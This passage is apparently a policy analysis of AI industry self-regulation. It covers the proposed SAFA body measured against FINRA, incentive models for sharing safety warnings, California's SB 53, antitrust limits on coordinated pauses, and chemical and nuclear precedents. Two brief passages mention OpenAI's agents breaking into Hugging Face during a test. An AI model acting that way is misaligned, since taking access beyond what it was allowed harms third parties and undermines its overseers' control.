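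FINRA's examiners inspect the brokerage. They can demand its records and question its staff, and a firm that refuses is breaking the rules. If the examiners find evidence of bad sales, FINRA can settle with the firm or bring a case before a hearing panel. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm, and can bar individual brokers from the industry. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

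Expulsion is a severe penalty because an expelled firm can no longer deal with the public. The threat of expulsion also makes the smaller penalties work, since a firm will usually pay a fine it resents to stay in business.

FINRA's rules also require public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but this does not fully protect its independence. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, mentions concerns about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board slowly loses sight of the public's priorities.

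### What SAFA would do, and the powers it lacks

The table compares FINRA with the plan for SAFA as The Information's sources described it in September. The last column covers what SAFA could do without a government supervisor.

| | FINRA | Reported SAFA plan | Without a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers who serve the public | Rules undecided | Any developer can stay out |
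| Rules | SEC can reject them | Standards for testing and for carrying out past pledges | SAFA can write rules, but no public authority has to approve them |
| Checking | FINRA inspects firms | Support for outside tests before release; SAFA may also test models itself | Possible if developers agree by contract |
| Reporting | Firms must report certain events, such as customer complaints | Rules on reporting safety and security incidents | Binds only developers that agree |
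| Qualifications | FINRA licenses securities staff | Standards for outside auditors | Possible, but nobody has to hire a certified auditor |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out | Fines possible by contract; expulsion leaves the developer free to sell its models |
| Appeal | To the SEC, then a federal court | Not set out | Private arbitration, or an ordinary lawsuit over the contract |

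SAFA could obtain much of this by contract. Its founders could sign an agreement that lets inspectors into their offices and fines them for releasing an untested model. But a company facing a large fine could leave, and would lose only SAFA's approval. Losing that approval might matter if big customers or insurers required it. A bank that bought only certified models, for example, would give SAFA some of the leverage over developers that FINRA gets from the law.

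SAFA's most useful planned function may be turning past pledges into specific practices, which needs little enforcement to have some effect. If a laboratory has promised to test its models thoroughly for help with biological weapons, SAFA could specify the tests, the minimum time outside experts get with the model, and the records the laboratory must keep. A journalist or customer could then ask the laboratory, as a yes-or-no question, whether it had met those specifications.

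The six signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 will probably have to choose their first outside auditors without the help of SAFA's standards for auditors. The accord set no timeline, but in December the signatories, which include all three of SAFA's founders, gave themselves until the end of the month to hire auditors. The founders had hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

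The working group had also discussed who might lead SAFA. According to 李, the names included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. Some people on the list had not been approached, and it was unclear which were still under consideration. 金融界 reported that the companies had contacted Krishnan about becoming chief executive.

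Two possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. Christiano also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so appointing him would raise the question of whether an adviser with ties to one of the authority's founding companies should help judge that company's models and those of its rivals.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

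SAFA itself would set the benchmarks that determine which models need an evaluation, according to 李. Its founders would therefore influence which of their competitors have to bear the cost of one. They could gain from a low threshold, which would burden more rivals, or from a high one, which would make membership more exclusive. Hassabis told Axios he expects the frontier label to be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset". That prestige would encourage developers to volunteer, but it would also hurt developers whose customers see that they lack the label, which gives the founders another reason to care where the threshold is set.

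A general benchmark can also miss a dangerous model. Hassabis would exempt anything below the frontier, such as models from universities and start-ups. A small model trained only on virus research might do badly on mathematics and coding tests but still substantially help someone make a weapon. The body could add separate thresholds for dangerous abilities, since Hassabis's proposal leaves the choice of benchmarks open.

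Coverage of open models is more contentious. Hassabis wanted the rules to apply to both open and closed frontier models from any country. The reported SAFA plan is narrower, at least at first. 李 wrote that Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be in the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models reached the thresholds.

There is a practical case for starting with three volunteer companies that build some of the most capable models. Hassabis stressed that the laboratories' future closed models would be dangerous too. But he also warned that within 18 months open models could have serious hacking, biological and nuclear capabilities beyond any government's control. Developers cannot recall an open model, so discovering a danger late does the most harm with these models, and a scheme that leaves most of them out for long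 would miss those cases.

SAFA would have even less power over Chinese developers. On the day Bloomberg reported the Treasury's proposal, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American ones. A private American body cannot make Moonshot submit its models. The US government could bar untested models from the American market, as Hassabis proposed for the later stage of his scheme, but people could still download them elsewhere. Hess reported that the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models. Nvidia and other technology companies opposed the ban.

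### Overlap with CAISI

CAISI already tests models for the government, so a second testing body could duplicate its work or weaken it. Members of SAFA's working group disagreed about whether SAFA should run tests. Some doubted that CAISI had the resources for the increasingly complicated tests that frontier models need, and wanted to supplement its work.

They had some grounds for doubt, since CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and left it without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). But SAFA would not solve that problem by hiring the same scarce experts at higher pay. A sensible division of work would leave national-security tests to CAISI, which can work with classified information, and have SAFA's auditors check whether a developer's own tests and safeguards meet the common standard. The companies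 had not settled the division when The Information described the plan.

### Meta, Nvidia and the stalled order

Accounts differ on how much Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia did to stop the federal version. According to 李, the draft order stalled because both men publicly opposed it. Stan mentions only that it lacked support inside the administration. According to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), which relied on Business Insider, Trump telephoned Zuckerberg in the week of August 17, and Zuckerberg raised objections but did not ask him to drop the plan. Zuckerberg argued that the regulator's appointees should share Trump's preference for light regulation.

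These accounts are compatible, since opposition from two powerful executives could be one reason officials failed to agree. They do not show that either man could have stopped the order alone. Semafor reported that in May, Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks persuaded the White House to put an earlier, separate order on hold. That order would have created some oversight of powerful new models without a licensing system. Musk, however, praised Hassabis's proposal in July.

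Sacks argued against government approval on the grounds of competition with China. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, he suggested that America was "tying itself in knots". A 30-day review is a disadvantage in a race where a rival may be only a few months behind, but a smaller one if the alternative is what happened to Anthropic in June, when the government intervened without warning and the company could not tell how long the delay would last.

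Zuckerberg and Huang did support a looser arrangement, the White House accord. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that Zuckerberg was its main author and that Huang helped gather support for it. The one-page text asks for an outside auditor, as SAFA's founders also want, but sets no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

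Zuckerberg described the accord as a start that the whole industry could accept. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the other executives agreed to it. SAFA's standards would be more detailed than the accord's, but fewer companies would back them. The accord's signatories could combine the two by adopting SAFA's standards for their auditors, but Meta and Nvidia would then be accepting rules written by three companies that are their competitors, customers or both.

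### Smaller rivals

Some people in the industry fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry, and that developers of open models in particular will have little say in its standards. Hassabis had tried to address these concerns in his proposal, which exempts models below the frontier, lets any organisation qualify as a frontier laboratory by building a good enough model, and gives open-source representatives seats on the board.

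This protects a start-up whose models are well behind the leaders, but not one that has just caught up. Google can wait a month for a review while it earns money from its other products, but a company with 40 employees and one model may be close to running out of cash. SAFA could charge fees in proportion to revenue and review a newcomer's first model more quickly without weakening the tests.

The harder problem is who votes on the standards. The SEC can reject a FINRA rule that large brokers have designed to hurt small ones. Smaller competitors of SAFA's founders would have no such regulator to appeal to, and would have to persuade the founders or sue them under antitrust law. An independent majority on the board would help, but SAFA's membership rules were still undecided in September.

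### Whether self-regulation is too weak

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised it at a conference in Amsterdam. According to 李, a person who had worked on the Frontier Model Forum was also sceptical, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a danger by founding a new institution, which may not solve the problem.

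SAFA's founders can fairly say that they asked for more than a private body. OpenAI supported the order that the White House put on hold in May, Hassabis wanted tests that would become mandatory, and Amodei wanted an agency that could block a release. On September 23, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and called for national and international standards. After the federal plan stalled, a private body was the remaining option, and it could at least develop tests that a government might later adopt.

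That history makes it less likely that the companies are using SAFA to avoid regulation, but it does not make SAFA stronger. Hassabis justified starting with a voluntary stage on the grounds that a binding one was supposed to follow, and only a government can provide that. Constantin observed in September that every binding review proposed in Washington had become voluntary. If SAFA works tolerably well, legislators may decide they don't need to act. The founders could reduce this risk by committing SAFA in its charter to accept a federal supervisor as soon as one exists, and by publishing which developers fail its tests.

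### Conditions for a credible body

Nguyen and colleagues wrote about the federal proposal before SAFA was publicly named, but most of their conditions apply to it. Two of the three authors have worked on AI in government, Nguyen at the National Security Agency and Tabassi at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Their first condition is about funding. They compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. They would therefore separate three jobs. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the work of defining "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that builds benchmarks. Institutions with a public-interest record would do the evaluations, such as the research organisation RAND together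 with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-rights group.

Under the SAFA plan, a body founded by three laboratories would do at least the first of these jobs. This would be fairly cheap to correct. Writing standards costs far less than the computing power for large-scale tests, so a few foundations could pay for it while the companies covered the rest.

The second condition is guaranteed access. Evaluators now see a model only when its developer lets them, under a confidentiality agreement and one release at a time. Nguyen and colleagues want companies to commit money and access together for several years, including access to models used only inside the company. SAFA's founders could put this in a contract without waiting for Congress. Evaluators could then also examine models that can cause trouble before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during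 a test.

Keeping information secret is harder without a government. A body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies, and some of its findings would be sensitive. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, confidential findings for the laboratory, and classified details for officials. They also want a small group of intelligence staff with security clearances to help evaluators test for current threats, without letting the government write the tests. SAFA could handle the first two levels of disclosure alone but would need a federal partner for the third.

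They also want evaluation to become a profession, with stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules, so that evaluators do not treat the job as a step towards working for a laboratory. Government scholarships that require a period of service could help recruit evaluators.

Their advice on measurement conflicts with part of Hassabis's plan. Benchmarks quickly become too easy, and a model can change after it has passed. They would therefore certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of one model's result on one date, and would label early evaluations as provisional. Hassabis proposed a test in the month before release that would eventually decide whether a model could enter the market. His test would give governments a clear result to enforce, but at present that result may be wrong. It would be better to use the test to catch obvious dangers and monitoring to catch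 the rest.

Nguyen and colleagues' last condition is that allied governments and public-interest groups get seats, and that work on subjects such as privacy gets protected funding. Otherwise, they expect other countries to distrust an American body funded by American companies. On September 22, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. SAFA's founders could offer some of those governments seats without anyone's permission.

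## What firms gain from taking part, and what it costs them

Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum publish guidance that anyone can read, so a company that joins either body must expect something more for its money and staff time. It may hope for earlier warnings, cheaper research, legal protection, a better reputation, influence over later laws, or some assurance that its rivals take the same precautions. In return, it pays fees, lends its experts, risks leaks and lawsuits, and may break antitrust law if the cooperation restricts competition too much.

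### Earlier warnings

Economists tried to put a value on shared warnings soon after the first ISACs opened. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modelled two firms that each set a security budget to minimise the sum of that budget and the expected loss from a break-in. When one firm shares part of what it has learned, the other gets some of the benefit of the first firm's spending for free.

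Suppose two firms would each spend $10 million on their own, and each shares half of what it learns. In the simplest version of the model, a dollar of shared spending protects the recipient as well as a dollar of its own. Each firm can then cut its budget by a third, to about $6.7 million, and stay as safe as before, because the other's work supplies the missing $3.3 million of protection.

Sharing can also leave a firm less safe. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm that receives shared information cuts its own security spending so far that its chance of a break-in rises by about 4%. The firm still comes out ahead because it saves more on security than it expects to lose. That trade is sensible for a firm protecting its own customer list, but more worrying for an AI developer, because a misused model can harm people who aren't its customers and whose losses don't appear in its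 budget.

Firms that share data about attacks may also become less attractive targets, according to a model by two Harvard researchers reported in Fisher (2003). An attacker who has found a new method can use it on fewer victims if the first victim warns other firms. The researchers thought many of these benefits would take time to appear.

### Why firms still hold back

When Gordon and colleagues let each firm choose how much to share, sharing collapsed. Suppose the first firm in the example stops sharing while the second still passes on half of what it learns. The second firm has to go back to spending $10 million. The first now receives $5 million of protection and needs to spend only $5 million itself, down from $6.7 million when both shared. It gains because the second firm does more work and still passes on half of the benefit for free. The second firm has the same incentive to stop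 sharing, and if both stop, each spends $10 million again.

As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues suggest that the sharing body charge each member for the losses its partners actually suffer. It would also pay each member a fixed sum, equal to the losses its partners could expect if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount on security. Each firm would then have a reason to take a partner's break-in as seriously as its own. But the body would need to verify every loss and know how each member's spending affects its risk, and OpenAI and Google seem unlikely to give the Frontier Model Forum that much information.

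Gordon and colleagues assume in their model that a firm's profits do not rise when its competitor suffers a break-in. They acknowledge that such a gain would be a further reason to withhold information. This reason could apply to AI developers, who compete for the same customers.

### An illustration: when sharing lasts

ISACs have survived for more than 25 years despite these incentives, partly because their members deal with one another repeatedly. A simple example with invented numbers shows when repeated dealings are enough to overcome the incentives.

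In a simple model, two firms each learn of one danger a month and choose whether to warn the other. Sending a warning does the sender harm *c*, through legal risk, staff time and lost advantage, and gives the receiver a benefit *b*. Each firm values a benefit next month at a fraction *d* of the same benefit today. If one firm withholds a warning, the other finds out with probability *q* and, if it does, ends the exchange for good.

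While both share, each firm gains *b* − *c* every month. Counting this month and all later ones, the exchange is worth:

V = (b − c) / (1 − d)

A firm that withholds one warning saves *c* at once. With probability *q* it loses the exchange from next month onwards, which is worth *d* × V today. Sharing is the better choice if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving:

q × d × V ≥ c

Substituting for V and multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives the condition:

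d × q × (b − c) ≥ c × (1 − d)

A firm that plans to withhold every month instead of once faces the same condition. The table uses b = 10 and d = 0.8.

| Cost of sending a warning (c) | Lowest chance of detection that keeps both firms sharing (q) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 1 |

If a warning costs more than 8, even certain detection won't keep the exchange going.

Legal protection lowers *c*, the cost of sharing a warning. If a new law cut that cost from 8 to 4, the exchange could survive even if only one in six withheld warnings were discovered. Auditing raises *q*, the chance of detection, so it can make up for weak legal protection. The firms also need to expect the exchange to continue. If *d* falls to 0.5, perhaps because legal protection keeps expiring, the *q* needed at a cost of 4 rises from 0.17 to 0.67.

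The condition is hardest to meet for some of the most valuable warnings. Reporting a jailbreak does a company relatively little harm, and if the company stays quiet, others may discover the jailbreak themselves and work out that somebody withheld it. A developer that reports what its unreleased model can do gives away commercial secrets, and if it says nothing, hardly anyone outside the company will know. Giving an auditor access to the developer's test results would therefore do more to encourage sharing than another promise to share.

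The illustration leaves out several complications. It assumes the firms are equals, but a leading laboratory may have more to tell than to learn. If warnings cost the leader 4 to send and the ones it receives are worth only 5, it will keep sharing only if detection is certain. In a group of six, ending the exchange would also punish the honest members, so the threat to end it is less believable. A silent firm may have had nothing to report, and a false accusation could destroy a useful exchange. The calculation also leaves out the public, for whom a warning may be worth far more than *b*.

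### Shared research costs

Much safety testing is the same at every laboratory. The AI Safety Fund helped pay for SecureBio's virology test, for example, so six companies do not each need to write their own. Gordon and colleagues describe earlier economic work on research joint ventures that supports such pooling. In that work, the public usually does best when firms coordinate their research and share the results but still compete to sell their products.

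Companies are more cautious about joint work on unreleased products. OpenAI and Anthropic's joint safety evaluation in 2025 covered only publicly released models. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, relayed the suggestion that antitrust worries may keep unreleased systems out of such projects. Commercial secrecy seems at least as good an explanation, since competitors would want to examine unreleased models most.

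### Legal protection and reputation

Membership adds limited legal protection, because the 2015 sharing act covers companies whether or not they belong to an industry body. The Forum's main legal benefit is its common agreement. Without it, six companies that all wanted to exchange warnings would need 15 two-party contracts.

Common practices may also help a company in court, because a developer accused of carelessness can point out that it did what its competitors do. This defence has limits. In 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, even though most of the industry did not carry them.

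The value of a good reputation is harder to establish. A Brookings commentary on California's AI safety law predicted that transparency reports and risk assessments would become normal expectations when companies buy AI products, raise money or acquire one another. If so, a developer with good safety procedures would win business. But a customer can read the risk assessment itself, and so has little reason to pay extra because the developer belongs to an industry body.

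### Influence over California's law

Influence over later law is easier to document. California's SB 53 applies its main duties to "large frontier developers". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), these are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that develop models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it approaches several subjects, the first of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*).

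Suppose the Forum's members agree that developers should measure a new model's danger by comparing it with last year's model. A member writes this method into its framework and cites the Forum as evidence of consensus. A critic who finds the method too lenient must then argue against the whole industry as well as one company. Whoever writes the best practices therefore helps define compliance. The member also gives up some freedom, because SB 53 requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

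The clause requires a developer to describe its approach but not to adopt any particular practice, and it does not specify which bodies' practices count. Partnership on AI's guidance could qualify, although "industry-consensus" better describes a text that only companies approved. A formal standard, such as the one INCITS is hosting, would fall under the clause's other two categories.

The version of the clause in the California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025) lists no amendments after the original 2025 act. Congress could still override the clause. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. Federal law would instead require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. If Congress enacted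 something similar, the companies' practices could become a reference point for the federal rules.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls for federal agencies that can set and enforce formal standards, and suggests that these could draw on best practices from industry commitments. The companies' practices would then be a starting point that an agency could reject or strengthen.

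Brookings found that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do, and Anthropic endorsed the final version partly on the grounds that it matched its own practice. Such a law requires little change from such a company and makes its less careful rivals catch up. This is good for the public if the practice is sound, but the company would benefit even if the practice were weak.

### The European code of practice

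Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum had much less visible influence on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission published the code in three separately written chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few that build the most advanced ones. Signing is voluntary, and a company may show compliance by other means. But the Act's duties are binding, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

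The Commission appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, who led the drafting of the safety chapter for nine months, according to their statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute. Companies did not control the drafting. Voluntary bodies could send the chairs material and argue for it, but the chairs decided what to do with it.

Partnership on AI wrote its November 2024 checklists partly for this process and counts the code among the policies it contributed to in 2025. It does not appear to have identified any passage that changed as a result. Its guidance and the final code both cover outside testing and incident reporting, but many other groups wanted those too, so the overlap is weak evidence that Partnership on AI influenced the code.

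The Forum's part is even harder to trace. It published its first technical reports on safety frameworks in April 2025, a few months before the drafting ended, which was too late to influence most of the work. Its members' own policies probably mattered more. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compares the safety measures in the code's third draft with public documents from over a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and collects passages relevant to individual measures. Companies had therefore already written about many of the draft's subjects under their own names, which suggests that a developer can influence a code by publishing a good policy without joining an industry body.

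### Assurance about rivals

A laboratory that slows down for safety wants to know that its competitors are doing the same. The break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman later said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. Some OpenAI researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao, compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown.

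The prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline is that everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better individually by breaking the agreement. The existing bodies do little to solve this problem, and the Forum publishes no checks on its members' safety reviews after admission. The auditors planned under the White House accord, or by SAFA, could be more useful. For example, an auditor could confirm to competitors that a laboratory had completed eight weeks of testing, without revealing the results.

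### Fees, staff time and legal exposure

The Forum's dues, probably about $500,000 a year for each member, are small for companies of this size. Staff time is probably the greater burden, because the employees who understand dangerous capabilities also test the next model. Google can spare someone for a year of fortnightly drafting meetings much more easily than a start-up with three safety researchers.

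Sharing a warning also gives more people the chance to leak it. Once a jailbreak leaks, it can't be made secret again, even if a contract makes the recipient pay for the leak. A frank account of a failure can become evidence in a lawsuit, as McGregor warned. Public promises carry a similar risk. It is easier to show that a developer broke a promise of 200 hours of outside testing than a promise to test "thoroughly", which may help explain why companies agree so readily to guidance without thresholds.

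### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Courts judge most joint projects under the "rule of reason", weighing a project's benefits to competition against its harms. They are much stricter with "naked restraints", agreements that do little except stop firms from competing, such as price-fixing. The table applies these principles to joint safety measures, although the details of a real case could change the result.

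| Joint measure | Likely antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods or jailbreaks | Low | Each company still decides what to sell and when |
| Paying for outside safety research | Low | The research limits nobody's products |
| Setting a common minimum test | Moderate | The test may burden smaller rivals more than the companies that wrote it |
| Exchanging details of unreleased models | Moderate to high | The details can reveal product plans |
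| Agreeing to delay releases or slow training | High | Customers get new products later because competitors agreed to hold them back |

An agreement between competitors to delay their models is legally risky, although a company can delay its own model for almost any reason and a government can order all companies to wait. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one.

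A safety motive may not protect firms from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competitive bidding and argued that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to delay a model for safety reasons would be making a similar argument, though they could reply that the delay addressed a particular hazard and that they would still compete on everything else.

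AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (September 21, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs accuse the four firms of coordinating to slow AI development in a way that may have harmed paying subscribers. Even if no agreement existed, the lawsuit gives other companies' lawyers a reason to keep their clients out of any discussion of a slowdown.

### What officials have said

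Companies lack up-to-date official advice on how competitors can cooperate without violating antitrust law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on the subject, which included "safety zones" for some joint projects. They then asked for public comments by April 24, 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). They were still working on replacements in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

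Omeed Assefi, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, sounded open to cooperation in early 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) quoted him as saying that collaborations that promote competition were "not only permissible but also encouraged". In April, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), he warned AI companies in particular against unlawful information-sharing and collaboration. His remarks allow for joint safety work, but a company can't tell from them which projects are legally safe.

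Officials were more hostile once companies asked for an exemption. In September, Dario Amodei called for a deliberate slowdown and for permission to coordinate it. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He stressed that this was his personal opinion. His complaint about barriers to entry resembles the one smaller rivals make against SAFA. The headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* suggests the administration took much the same view in October.

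The suspicion is reasonable when the leading companies want to slow the whole market, since a pause would protect their lead. It is much less convincing when companies exchange jailbreaks, because that keeps newcomers out of the market only if they cannot join the exchange.

### The proposed exemption

In July 2026 U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would let companies exchange information about severe AI risks in good faith. The risks include help with weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and theft by hostile countries. Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

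Under the bill, a company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. Companies that receive information would need internal controls to prevent its use for other purposes, and the exemption for sharing would not cover price-fixing or dividing up a market. The Justice Department would not have to approve a delay in advance, but it could ask a court to stop one likely to increase the overall risk. An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have required notice to the FTC as well.

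In the sharing illustration, the bill would lower *c*, but by less than full immunity would, because a company might still have to defend itself in court.

Google and a software trade association endorsed the bill in a release from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Denise Anderson of Health-ISAC argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that warnings about AI threats would also protect hospitals and their patients. Senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill and at one point secured a narrow version (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

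The case for the bill depends on how much fear of antitrust law keeps companies from cooperating. Bloomberg reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information about adversarial distillation through the Forum. A later article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, nevertheless uses adversarial distillation as its example and describes the companies' response as uncoordinated. The article's stronger point is that start-ups and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are outside the Forum and so cannot rely on its agreement.

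Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption but thought official guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Several favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a project they have described. Just Security notes that these letters often take months, which is too slow for an urgent threat. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves companies more room to cooperate than one would think from the debate.

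A standing letter covering jailbreaks, test methods and incident warnings would avoid most of the delay, because companies could obtain it before an emergency. But an agreed slowdown would affect customers, smaller rivals and national policy, so a public authority should at least have to approve it, whereas the Senate bill requires only notice.

### What civil-society members gain and lose

Partnership on AI requires an annual contribution from companies but not from non-profit members. Non-profits can meet the engineers who will have to carry out a recommendation and object to a weak sentence while it is still easy to change. If a state later treats the guidance as a best practice, it could affect developers that had no part in writing it.

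For an advocacy group, the main drawbacks of taking part are lost time and independence. A group with two AI specialists may have to choose between a working group and a legislative hearing, which can lead to a binding rule. A firm that wants to defend weak guidance can also say that a civil-liberties group helped write it, even if the group argued for something stronger and lost. Few readers of a press release will look up Partnership on AI's disclaimer about its contributors' views.

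Secrecy can leave these groups with even less. The Forum does not admit them, and the Senate bill would keep companies' notices of joint delays from the public. A consumer group might then never learn that several developers had agreed to delay a product, or what danger led them to do so.

A well-known group could ask for better terms before it joins. The most useful term would be a right to publish its dissent in the same document as the recommendations, so that a company could not cite the group's participation without also showing the group's objections.

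## Whether membership changes what firms do

A firm can get most of the benefits of membership without changing how it builds or tests anything. Older industries are the easiest place to study whether members behave better, because governments have collected comparable records there for years. The evidence on AI companies includes scores based on their public promises and, since the summer of 2026, a series of incidents that tested how readily they warn others.

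### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to adopt. Jennifer Nash, who studied such codes, found that they appear in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control, a description that would fit AI in 2026.

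Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for pollution. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and let each company decide how much to reduce and how, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

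In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including years before and after the programme began. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were mostly large and owned about a third of the facilities.

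King and Lenox weighted emissions by toxicity, because a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another. A pound of the most dangerous substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each one was above or below that level. They could therefore compare a large pesticide plant with similar plants instead of with a small maker of industrial gases.

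Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members, but this second finding is less certain. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference pointed the same way but was no longer statistically significant. That stricter test relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, since the others' membership never changed. The safest reading is that the programme did not make its members improve faster than other firms, and may have slowed their improvement.

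King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. A firm with a poor record could join, share in the programme's good reputation, and do little. Membership also made firms look alike, so outsiders found it harder to single out the worst. In *Policing Pollution*, Cunningham (1994) had already identified similar collective-action problems in Responsible Care in Australia.

The same data can also be read more favourably. The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and its rate of improvement rose after 1990. Members kept improving at about their old pace, while other firms sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to firms that had not joined. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss part of its benefit. The same problem could affect studies of AI guidance, because companies outside Partnership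 on AI and the Frontier Model Forum can read what those bodies publish.

Responsible Care later became stricter. A defender of the programme quoted in The Duke Chronicle (2002) said the industry had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

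### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on well over 100 interviews and describes appalling safety practices before the accident and a dramatic improvement afterwards. Rees considers the institute a powerful force behind that change.

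INPO sends teams of experienced plant operators to inspect each plant. The inspectors know where problems tend to arise and can compare the plant with others. Nuclear companies also have an unusually direct reason to care about one another's mistakes, because a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, makes them share the cost of a major accident at any American plant. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, says a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

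The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, had powers that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) lacked. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.
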